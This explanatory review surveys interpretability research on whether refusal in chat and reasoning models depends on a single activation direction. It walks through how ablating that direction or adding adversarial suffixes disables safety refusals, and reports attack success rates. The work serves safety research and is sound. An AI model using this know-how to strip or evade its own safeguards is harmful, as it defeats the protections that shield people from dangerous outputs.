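# Is the Low-Dimensional Encoding of Safety Behavior in Language Models a Training Artifact or Inevitable?

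## What it means for a safety behavior to be low-dimensional

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies train chat assistants built on these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Researchers have found that refusal is often low-dimensional, meaning that whether a model refuses depends largely on one combination, or a handful of combinations, of the thousands of numbers it computes at each step. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one such combination in each of 13 open chat models.

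Researchers disagree about why safety behavior is low-dimensional. It may be an artifact of how developers currently teach models to refuse, in which case different training would spread the encoding over more dimensions, or any training might produce the same result. The answer matters for safety because a refusal that depends on one quantity fails when something suppresses that quantity. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested six kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) and found that all six lowered this quantity, by up to 83%.

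### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Gradient descent shifts each of the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. The result is a base model that continues text fluently. Its training text included plenty of writing about crime and poison, but nobody has yet trained it specifically to refuse requests.

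Safety fine-tuning follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers pair harmful prompts with example refusals, and the model learns to imitate the refusals token by token. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token in the example. If a refusal starts with "I" and the model gave "I" a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3; at 90% it is about 0.1. Preference optimization trains the model to favor the better of two answers, and DPO and ORPO are common versions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a separate model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores derive from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

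Developers often chain these methods. The open OLMo 2 models, for example, went from a base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning, with a checkpoint saved after each stage. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compares those checkpoints and warns that they differ in data, objective and optimization history at once. A change between two checkpoints therefore cannot be attributed to any one of these factors.

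### Activations, directions and two tests of cause

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token position. The OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the running activation as a residual stream. In each layer, the attention part reads from the stream and adds information drawn from the current and earlier tokens. The MLP part, a small network that works on each position separately, then reads from the updated stream and adds its own output. Each layer's output stays in the stream until another layer cancels it.

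A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of the coordinates. Researchers usually look for the refusal direction with a difference in means, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. In a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmless prompts give the activations (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two harmful prompts give (3, 5) and (5, 5). The harmless average is (1, 1) and the harmful average is (4, 5), so the difference in means is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8).

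The projection of an activation onto r measures how far the activation extends in the direction of r. It is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the harmful prompt at (5, 5) and 2 for the harmless prompt at (2, 1). Ablation subtracts the component along r, which gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6) for the harmful prompt and (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6) for the harmless one. The activations for the other harmful prompt and the other harmless prompt also become identical to each other, so no later computation can use these activations to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the model stops refusing after ablation, its refusals depended on r.

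Steering is the opposite test. Adding (3, 4) to a harmless prompt's activation of (2, 1) gives (5, 5), the activation of a harmful prompt. If the model then refuses the harmless prompt, the direction is enough to produce refusal.

The two tests provide the evidence, because the difference in means is always a single vector, whatever the underlying structure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forming a representation from using it, since an outside classifier may detect a feature in the activations that the model never uses. It adds that a claim about representation has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of prompts. A successful test also does not show that the direction is the only one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a direction that steers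 refusal need not be a unique or complete description of how the model represents it.

### Counting directions with stable rank

To estimate how many directions the activations of harmful prompts occupy, one can subtract the average harmless activation from each harmful one and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of that matrix measure how much of it lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The ordinary rank counts the nonzero singular values, which is of little use with real data because even slight noise makes nearly all of them nonzero. Stable rank accounts for their sizes by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value.

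A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 1 + 1) / 100 = 1.02. One with singular values 5, 5 and 5 has a stable rank of (25 + 25 + 25) / 25 = 3. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 3, but nearly all the weight of the first lies along one direction. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however many singular values there are.

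Ipsen and Saibaba also show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can push the stable rank to its maximum or minimum. Stretching some axes of the activations can therefore change the result, so comparisons between layers or models need care. A shared shift can also lower the stable rank. In the two-dimensional example, the rows (2, 4) and (4, 4) have a stable rank of 1.02, mostly because both harmful prompts moved the same way from the harmless average. A low value establishes that common movement, but the smaller differences between prompts may still affect behavior.

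### Four meanings of "distributed"

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects findings that locate safety in a small band of middle layers, in roughly 5% of neurons, in one vector, or in several vectors. These findings mostly answer different questions, even though they seem to compete, and calling safety "distributed" makes that difference hard to see.

**Spread over many neurons.** The vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) has length 1 and draws equally on four neurons. It is still one direction: a single number, the projection, says how far an activation extends along it. Rotate the axes and the same vector becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted that one can rotate the whole residual stream in this way, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing what the model does. The number of coordinates that a direction touches is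 thus largely a matter of bookkeeping. (Not entirely: Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and provisionally blamed Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales updates coordinate by coordinate. Inside an MLP the axes matter for a firmer reason, since a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.)

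*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports transplanting weights in two pairs of models. On every harmful benchmark, MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights did, and mid-network blocks mattered most. These results concern where in the network refusal is produced, which doesn't determine how many directions it uses, because several layers can write to the same direction and a single layer can write to several.

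**Geometric dimension** is the number of directions needed to describe the variation linked to a behavior. It can exceed one even for ordinary concepts. Lee and colleagues cite work in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) develops the distinction between one-dimensional and multi-dimensional features. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for cones of refusal directions. A cone is the set of directions formed by adding non-negative amounts of a few perpendicular directions, and they required every direction in it to pass both the ablation and the steering test.

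A behavior is **functionally redundant** if it survives when some of the directions that can produce it are removed. High geometric dimension does not guarantee redundancy. For example, suppose harmless prompts have activations at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (5, 3) and (3, 5). If a model refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 6, ablating either axis leaves a sum of at most 5, and refusal fails. If it instead refuses when either coordinate exceeds 2, ablating one axis leaves at least 3 on the other, and refusal survives. The activations and their stable rank are the same in both cases, and only the rule that later layers apply to them differs.

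The same example shows why a cone is weak evidence of several mechanisms. In the model that adds the coordinates, every direction between the two axes passes both tests, given a large enough push, even though the model's behavior depends only on the sum. The second model's redundancy is also limited. Its difference in means is the diagonal, (4, 4), and ablating the diagonal turns (5, 3) into (1, −1), which is below the threshold in both coordinates. A claim of redundancy therefore always has to specify which removals the behavior withstands.

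Perpendicular directions may still not be independent, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet only if ablating either one does not change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer examined. Coalson and Hong use a more practical standard, which is whether ablating one direction is enough to disable refusal. It was enough in the four models they checked, so although they accept that refusal involves several features, they conclude that any redundancy "is therefore not functional."

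### The rival explanations

One explanation is that safety behavior is low-dimensional because the refusals in the training data are so uniform. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) observes that refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that safety-trained Llama and Gemma models differ from their base versions mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. Labunets argues that when a model is trained to answer thousands of harmful prompts with the same first word, training pushes all their activations in the same direction. Similarity among the prompts may also contribute. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusal spreads from one toxic prompt to others during training because such prompts are so similar. An easy test would be to train on the same prompts but vary how the refusals open, which should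 increase the number of directions if the explanation is right.

Coalson and Hong point to the training objective. SFT and RLHF reward the right output without constraining how the model produces it, so the objective provides no incentive to learn a backup mechanism. This explains well why redundancy should be missing, but it explains less well why the directions should be few. An objective that doesn't constrain internal structure also allows the behavior to spread across many directions, so a preference for compact solutions has to come from elsewhere. The narrower claim that one particular training method is responsible already looks doubtful. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models, including Qwen and Yi models aligned by fine-tuning and Gemma and Llama models aligned by preference optimization, and found the single direction in both groups.

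On a third view, the low-dimensional encoding forms before safety training. The base model learns from pretraining to distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones, and fine-tuning only connects this existing concept of harm to refusal. In Lee and colleagues' terms, pretraining would form the representation and safety fine-tuning would put it to use. If so, the direction should be present in the base model and point roughly the same way after fine-tuning, however the developers word the refusals.

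The remaining possible explanations are more general. Gradient training may favor few directions for almost anything a network learns, though existing theory only partly supports this. Lee and colleagues note that the proofs cover the last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Alternatively, safety behavior may be low-dimensional because refusing is a yes-or-no decision. The averages of two groups differ along one direction, and the averages of k groups differ along at most k − 1, so a choice among many responses can involve more directions than a choice between two.

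| Explanation | Varied refusals, same prompts | New objective, same data | Where else few directions should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform refusal data | More directions | Little change | Behaviors trained on repetitive answers |
| Training objective | Little change | More directions, or working redundancy | Behaviors trained with the same objective |
| Concept inherited from pretraining | Little change | Little change | The base model, before safety fine-tuning |
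| Gradient training in general | Little change | Little change | Nearly everything a network learns |
| Yes-or-no decision | Little change | Little change | Other two-way choices, but not many-way ones |

These explanations can be true together. For example, pretraining might give the model a compact concept of harm, and training on repetitive refusals might then tie its behavior to that concept alone.

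### What "inevitable" could mean

The weakest claim is that low-dimensional refusal is inevitable under current training methods. Surveys of released models can support this claim. It is also compatible with calling low-dimensional refusal an artifact of training, so people who say "artifact" and people who say "inevitable" might not disagree.

A stronger claim is that any gradient training would produce a low-dimensional encoding of safety behavior, whatever the data or objective. A survey of released models cannot establish this, because they cover only a small part of what developers could try. A single counterexample would refute it, such as a model that gradient descent has trained to refuse through several independent directions.

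The fact that a model must either comply or refuse does not establish the strongest claim, that the task itself requires compactness. The model above that refuses when either coordinate exceeds 2 outputs a single yes or no, but it has two routes to refusal, and ablating either axis leaves the other working. A binary output limits what the last step has to express but does not determine how many directions the earlier layers use. Whether training ever produces such an arrangement is a separate, empirical question.

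## How many directions refusal takes in released chat models

Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction controls refusal, based on tests of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Later studies found more directions, sometimes in the same models. The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because a model can use many directions to assess a request and still depend on one to refuse it.

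### The evidence for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions, such as a request to develop a computer virus, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college. They computed a difference in means between the two sets at every layer and at each token that follows the user's request in the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

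They tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the one whose ablation most reduced refusal, considering only candidates that met two conditions. Adding the direction had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. At this stage they measured refusal by the probability of a typical refusal opening such as "I". They excluded the last fifth of the layers because ablating a direction there might simply prevent the model from producing that word.

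They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position while each model answered 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, which covers ten kinds of harm. The models had refused nearly all of these instructions without the ablation, but now they refused fewer and gave some unsafe answers. For the steering test, they added the direction at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

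Ablation did little other damage, so the direction has a fairly specific role. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, although all 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Ablation was much less effective on Llama 2 when the model had its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). On HarmBench, a set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate under ablation was 62.9% for Llama 2 70B without a system prompt but only 4.4% with the default one. For Llama 2 7B, it was 79.9% without and 22.6% with. The prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but the same text barely protected Qwen 7B, whose attack success rate under ablation was still 75.5%. Evidently something other than the ablated direction can keep Llama 2 from complying, but Arditi and colleagues do not establish what it is.

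Llama 3 70B barely passed the steering requirement during selection. With the direction added, its average score on harmless requests corresponds to about a 53% chance that the answer opens with a refusal, compared with more than 99.9% for Llama 3 8B. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

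Harm and refusal usually occur together, so averaging over harmful and harmless prompts cannot separate the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

Researchers compared the activations for harmful requests that the models accepted with those for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless requests. At the last token of the user's request, they were closer to the activations for refused harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. The first position seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it. Consistent with this, the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers deleted the template tokens after the request.

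Zhao and colleagues then took a difference in means at the first position and called the result the harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, they report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To test whether the directions differ in meaning, the researchers appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, steering along the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The bomb request is more informative, because a direction that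 represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to produce negative replies whatever the question.

Models may represent harmfulness along many directions. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the category of risk, whereas refusal directions are more alike across categories. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) describes an experiment that used a separate linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction, for each of many kinds of harm. The probes accurately classified new prompts in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

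However, a model can encode that a request is harmful and still comply. The jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues examined lowered the refusal signal overall, but under some of them the activations still resembled those of harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) therefore proposes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

### Different reasons for refusing

Chat models also refuse requests that are not dangerous, such as those that are too vague to answer or that call for abilities the model lacks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. It estimates a direction for each category from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

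In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were nearly the same, at 0.92. Those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, since directions from different samples of prompts in the same category had similarities of about 0.95 or more.

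A cosine similarity of 0.5 indicates a large common part, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. For example, if s, p₁ and p₂ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, then v₁ = (s + p₁)/√2 and v₂ = (s + p₂)/√2 each mix the shared vector s equally with a private one, and their cosine similarity is 1/2. But some of the common part in Gemma may come from the method. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts, so any peculiarity of that pool affects all ten directions.

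The directions also differ in the kind of refusal they produce. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along each one and classified the reasons it gave for refusing 25 harmful prompts. Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal when steered along the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethics in every refusal when steered along the direction from inappropriate topics. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3, where the first direction most often produced safety-based refusals.

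Joad and colleagues found evidence against the subject matter of the prompts as the explanation for such differences. Every category covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all 11. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the direction. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals that cited its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewritings, three moved the count by 4 to 7 and two did not move it as intended. The reason for refusing does influence the direction, but the evidence is strong in only one of the six cases.

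Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a similar mixture by measuring what an extra round of safety training changed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, already a chat model, to refuse a range of jailbreaks. At each layer, they fitted a matrix W and vector b so that Wx + b approximated the new activation for each old activation x. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. The singular values of W − I therefore rank directions by how much training altered the activations along them.

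The largest direction predicted refusal in the later layers, and removing the one at layer 25 left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One direction at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" and was associated with a weaker refusal signal at layer 25. Removing another layer-14 direction stopped the model from refusing PAIR jailbreaks, but it still refused the other types.

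The number of directions also depended on the layer and the training method. Pan and colleagues counted how many were needed to account for a set share of the change. After SFT, one was enough in each of the first ten layers. The count peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suspect that the paired answers in the DPO data led to more diverse outputs. The two runs differed in both data and objective, so either or both could explain the difference.

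### Several directions for the same refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues also challenged a narrower claim that the evidence above does not rule out, that there is a single direction for refusing dangerous requests in particular. Their search did not rely on averages. They started from a random direction, kept the model's weights fixed, and used gradient descent to adjust the direction toward three goals: the model should answer harmful requests when the direction is ablated, refuse harmless requests when it is added, and otherwise behave as before on harmless requests.

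The same search can adjust several perpendicular directions at once to form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. As the cones gained dimensions, their least effective directions became much weaker. This happened at fewer dimensions in small models, possibly because their activations are smaller. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has activations of 1,536 numbers, compared with 5,120 for the 14B version.

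Since one mechanism can produce a cone of effective directions, the researchers also searched for directions that meet their stricter standard of representational independence. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference in means and of every direction found before it. They found several whose ablation led to compliance much more often than ablating a random direction did, but directions found later had weaker effects. The researchers suggest that each added constraint may make the search harder, or that the model may have only a limited number of independent directions. Their results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

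Ablating the independent directions together had a larger effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each direction added. With four directions, it exceeded the rate for the difference in means, and adding more raised it only a little. Combining differences in means from several layers gave no such improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

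Even if they are right, the mechanisms are not fully redundant, because ablating a single independent direction was enough to make the model comply with some requests. This is consistent with a model that adds up several contributions and refuses when the total passes a threshold, since each further ablation would bring more requests below the threshold.

### How one switch can have many directions

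A simple model shows why steering and ablation can give different counts. Suppose a network refuses whenever w · x, the projection of its activation x onto a unit vector w, exceeds a threshold. Only one direction, w, controls refusal in this network. Adding a times another unit vector v to the activation changes the projection by a(w · v). Steering along any direction that has a positive cosine similarity with w will therefore cause refusal if a is large enough, and half of all directions meet that condition.

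Ablating v lowers the projection of the activation x onto the switch direction w by (w · v)(v · x), which is large only if v is close to w and x has a large component along v. If harmful activations lie along w, ablating a direction with cosine similarity c to w removes only c² of the signal, or a quarter when c is 0.5.

For example, suppose the network refuses when an activation's dot product with w = (1, 0) exceeds a threshold of 3, and let v be the direction (0.6, 0.8). Pushing a harmless activation at (0, 0) ten units along v gives (6, 8), and the network refuses. Ablating v from a harmful activation at (5, 0) gives (3.2, −2.4), which is still above the threshold, so the network still refuses. v therefore passes the steering test and fails the ablation test, even though refusal depends on only one direction, w.

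Joad and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. They steered along each of the 11 category directions on a test set where the unmodified model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 88% of benign ones. They describe the directions as a shared one-dimensional control knob.

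The directions differed more in how often they caused refusals at lower strengths. At 30% of the highest strength, the direction for unqualified professional advice made Gemma refuse 82% of benign prompts, compared with 38% for the direction from incomplete requests. The simple model predicts such a gap, since a direction further from the switch must be applied more strongly to have the same effect. The agreement at the highest strength is weaker evidence for a common mechanism, because almost every answer at that strength is a refusal.

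Ablation gave the opposite result. For ten of the 11 category directions, Gemma still refused at least 96% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused after the direction was ablated. For the eleventh, it still refused 86%.

Joad and colleagues looked for a common component using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features again raised refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Steering with random sets of ten features had much weaker effects.

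They also compared the top 1,000 features of each category, out of 16,384. At each of the three layers they examined, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. They interpret this as a shared core of refusal features, with a tail of specialized ones that affect the style of the refusal. The size of the core is uncertain, because the lists are far longer than the ten features used for steering and may include many that hardly distinguish the two groups of prompts.

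The other findings also fit a network in which many directions feed one switch. In the study by Pan and colleagues, small directions at layer 14 raised or lowered the dominant direction at layer 25. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues identified can trigger a refusal without resembling the refusal direction. Such a model has high geometric dimension, because it takes many directions to describe how the model processes requests, but low functional redundancy, because every route passes through the same switch.

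Refusals for reasons other than safety are a partial exception. When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma no longer refused any of their 47 crime prompts or 47 hate speech prompts. It still refused between 34% and 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as a person. These refusals evidently do not depend entirely on the safety direction, but whatever else produces them does not stop the model from answering dangerous requests.

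### How far to trust the estimates

A difference in means is always a single vector, so it can't show how many directions refusal takes. That evidence has to come from ablation and steering, and their results depend heavily on which prompts go into the averages. For example, in the appendices to their study, Joad and colleagues estimated several directions for the same models from small sets of prompts, then measured how many harmful prompts the models did not refuse after ablation.

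| Prompts used to estimate the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, refused by the tested model | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| 32 harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, selected by the dataset's own refusal labels | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| 33 prompts spread over all 11 categories (average of five samples) | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Short questions with clear refusals, from all categories (average of five samples) | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |

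The first two rows use the same number of prompts from the same dataset, WildGuardMix, and yet the effect in Gemma differs by a factor of about 40. Chance matters as well: in Qwen, the five samples behind the third row ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. (The Llama figures are less certain, because the test prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused.)

These results weaken one argument for multiple directions. Joad and colleagues take the poor performance of single-category directions as a sign that refusal has several components, and report that a direction mixed from all categories works on 87%, 70% and 81% of prompts in the three models. According to their appendices, those figures come from the best recipe for each model, and the Qwen figure uses a direction built from WildGuardMix prompts alone. A single-category direction can therefore fail because it is a poor estimate of the refusal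 direction, even if there is only one. Arditi and colleagues' claim that such a direction exists is less exposed to this problem, because one working direction is enough to establish it, however many other estimates fail.

The two sets of prompts may also differ in subject or tone, not just in harm. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from collections written to test safety and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of everyday tasks, so the difference in means could include these other differences. The steering and ablation tests screen out a direction that encodes only tone, because it would not affect refusal, but a direction that mixes tone and refusal could still pass. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient search lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than the difference in means did, which hints at such a mixture.

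Joad and colleagues held harm constant by computing a direction from refused and answered prompts that were all benign. Its cosine similarity to the usual refusal direction was only about 0.1, though the two should be similar if the usual method isolated refusal itself. The usual direction therefore reflects the harmfulness of the prompts as well as the refusal, which fits the separation Zhao and colleagues found between the two.

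Gradient search has a different weakness, which is that it can find directions that change the output but play little part when the model reads an ordinary prompt. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by searching for text that, added to a harmful prompt, would suppress one of their independent directions. They found such text, and the resulting prompts got past the model's refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. This shows that text can suppress the direction, but because the search was designed to find text that does so, it doesn't establish that the direction matters for ordinary prompts.

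Arditi and colleagues have somewhat better evidence on this point. They found that a suffix that bypasses refusal in Qwen 1.8B strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random suffixes of the same length did not. They acknowledge that they tested only one such suffix on one model.

The gradient search also depends partly on the method it was meant to improve on. Wollschläger and colleagues generated their example answers by ablating the difference in means and their example refusals by adding it. They note that optimizing every direction toward the same examples may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The true number of directions could be higher than they found if the search missed some, or lower if some of the directions have no role in normal use.

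The way researchers count refusals adds a smaller error. Arditi and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and used a second model to judge whether the answers were harmful. Joad and colleagues tested phrase matching on 401 responses whose labels human annotators agreed on. It was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. An error of that size cannot account for a change from near-universal refusal to frequent compliance, but it can obscure differences between weak directions.

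### Why released models cannot settle the origin

In all the models that these researchers studied, the possible causes of compact refusal occur together. Arditi and colleagues, for example, tested five model families. In four of them, they could detect refusals by checking for a single opening token, which corresponded to "I cannot" in Gemma and Llama and to "I'm sorry" in Yi. The fifth, Qwen, needed two. The models with a single effective refusal direction therefore also have very uniform refusals. The uniformity could have produced the direction, or a compact direction could make the same opening likely every time.

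The effect of the training objective is no easier to isolate, because the fine-tuned and the preference-optimized models among the 13 also differ in architecture, pretraining data and safety data. No developer had trained any of the 13 to refuse through several independent directions, so comparing them cannot show what an objective that rewards such redundancy would produce.

The separation of harm from refusal fits two accounts. Models could have learned a concept of harm in pretraining, which safety training then connected to refusal, or they could have learned both during safety training. Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models, so their results can't distinguish between these accounts without similar tests on base models.

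Pan and colleagues come closest to observing how refusal directions originate, since they compared activations before and after training. Several of the small directions they found correspond to features of the jailbreaks in their data, which suggests that the training examples influence which directions appear. They expect more varied data to produce more directions, but did not test this. Their starting model had already been through safety training, so the comparison cannot show where its existing refusal direction came from. Their method also cannot detect features that training left unchanged, such as an existing ability to recognize toxic content.

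The studies also cover a limited range of models. Joad and colleagues studied models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but caution that their result may not hold for proprietary or future systems. All 13 of their models answer immediately, whereas many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, which gives them more chances to decide whether to refuse.

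## Refusal in models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often many paragraphs long, before its final answer. It can decide whether to refuse before the chain starts, at any point during it, or when it starts the answer. Some developers also train these models to reason about a written safety policy, a method called deliberative alignment. If refusal in chat models is compact only because those models must decide by their first words, it should be less compact in reasoning models.

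### Spread over time and spread over directions

A model can form its decision to refuse over many sentences of reasoning, and that decision can still depend on a single direction. Suppose a model refuses when the projection of its activation onto a unit vector r exceeds 3.5 at the end of the chain of thought. The prompt contributes 2, and each of three sentences about the risks adds 1, for a total of 5. Deleting any one of these sentences lowers the projection to 4, so the model still refuses. Ablating r at every token lowers it to 0, so the model no longer refuses.

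Refusal would be spread over multiple directions in the functional sense if the sentences in the reasoning contributed along different directions and the model still refused after one of those directions was ablated. Resampling the text can't test this, because it shows only when the outcome becomes fixed. Researchers have to ablate a direction at every token while the model generates new reasoning.

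### When the decision forms

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi studied four open models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). DeepSeek made two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Qwen), by fine-tuning existing models on about 800,000 samples from its much larger R1 model. DeepSeek documents no separate safety training for either. Qwen3-8B was also trained using a larger model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment. Deliberative alignment first trains a model to imitate reasoning about safety rules, then trains it further with rewards from a judge model.

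For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, each model wrote five reasoning chains and five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In R1-Llama, the standard deviation of a prompt's scores averaged 0.212 across all chains and 0.108 among answers from the same chain. In GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003. Part of this difference comes from sample size, since the standard deviation of five scores tends to be smaller than that of 25. But sample size cannot explain the clearest cases. On one prompt, R1-Llama refused in all ten answers from each of three chains and complied fully in all ten from each of the other two.

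The researchers used 32 prompts of this kind for each of two models, R1-Llama and GPT-OSS, to find where in the reasoning such decisions form. They cut each chain after each sentence in turn and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. If the ten outcomes differ, the decision is still open at that point. In R1-Llama, the variation in outcomes fell sharply within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS, it fell gradually along the chain.

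Small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether R1-Llama refused. On a prompt about identity theft, the average score over 15 continuations was 0.98 when the opening presented the topic as something the model was trying to work out, and 0.00 when it noted that someone was asking about it. R1-Qwen gave similar results with the same sentences (1.00 and 0.13), perhaps because both models learned from R1.

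These prompts are unusual because the researchers selected only those with a standard deviation of at least 0.43 across chains. GPT-OSS averaged 0.045, so at most about a tenth of its prompts can have met that condition. For most prompts, GPT-OSS reached much the same outcome whichever chain it wrote. The outcome may have been fixed before the chain began, or the reasoning may have reliably led to it.

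In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would finally refuse or answer, using its activation at the first token of its reasoning. They tested GPT-OSS, Qwen3-8B and two other models. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random refused prompt above a random answered one, was between 0.84 and 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. The first word itself predicted little or nothing about the outcome.

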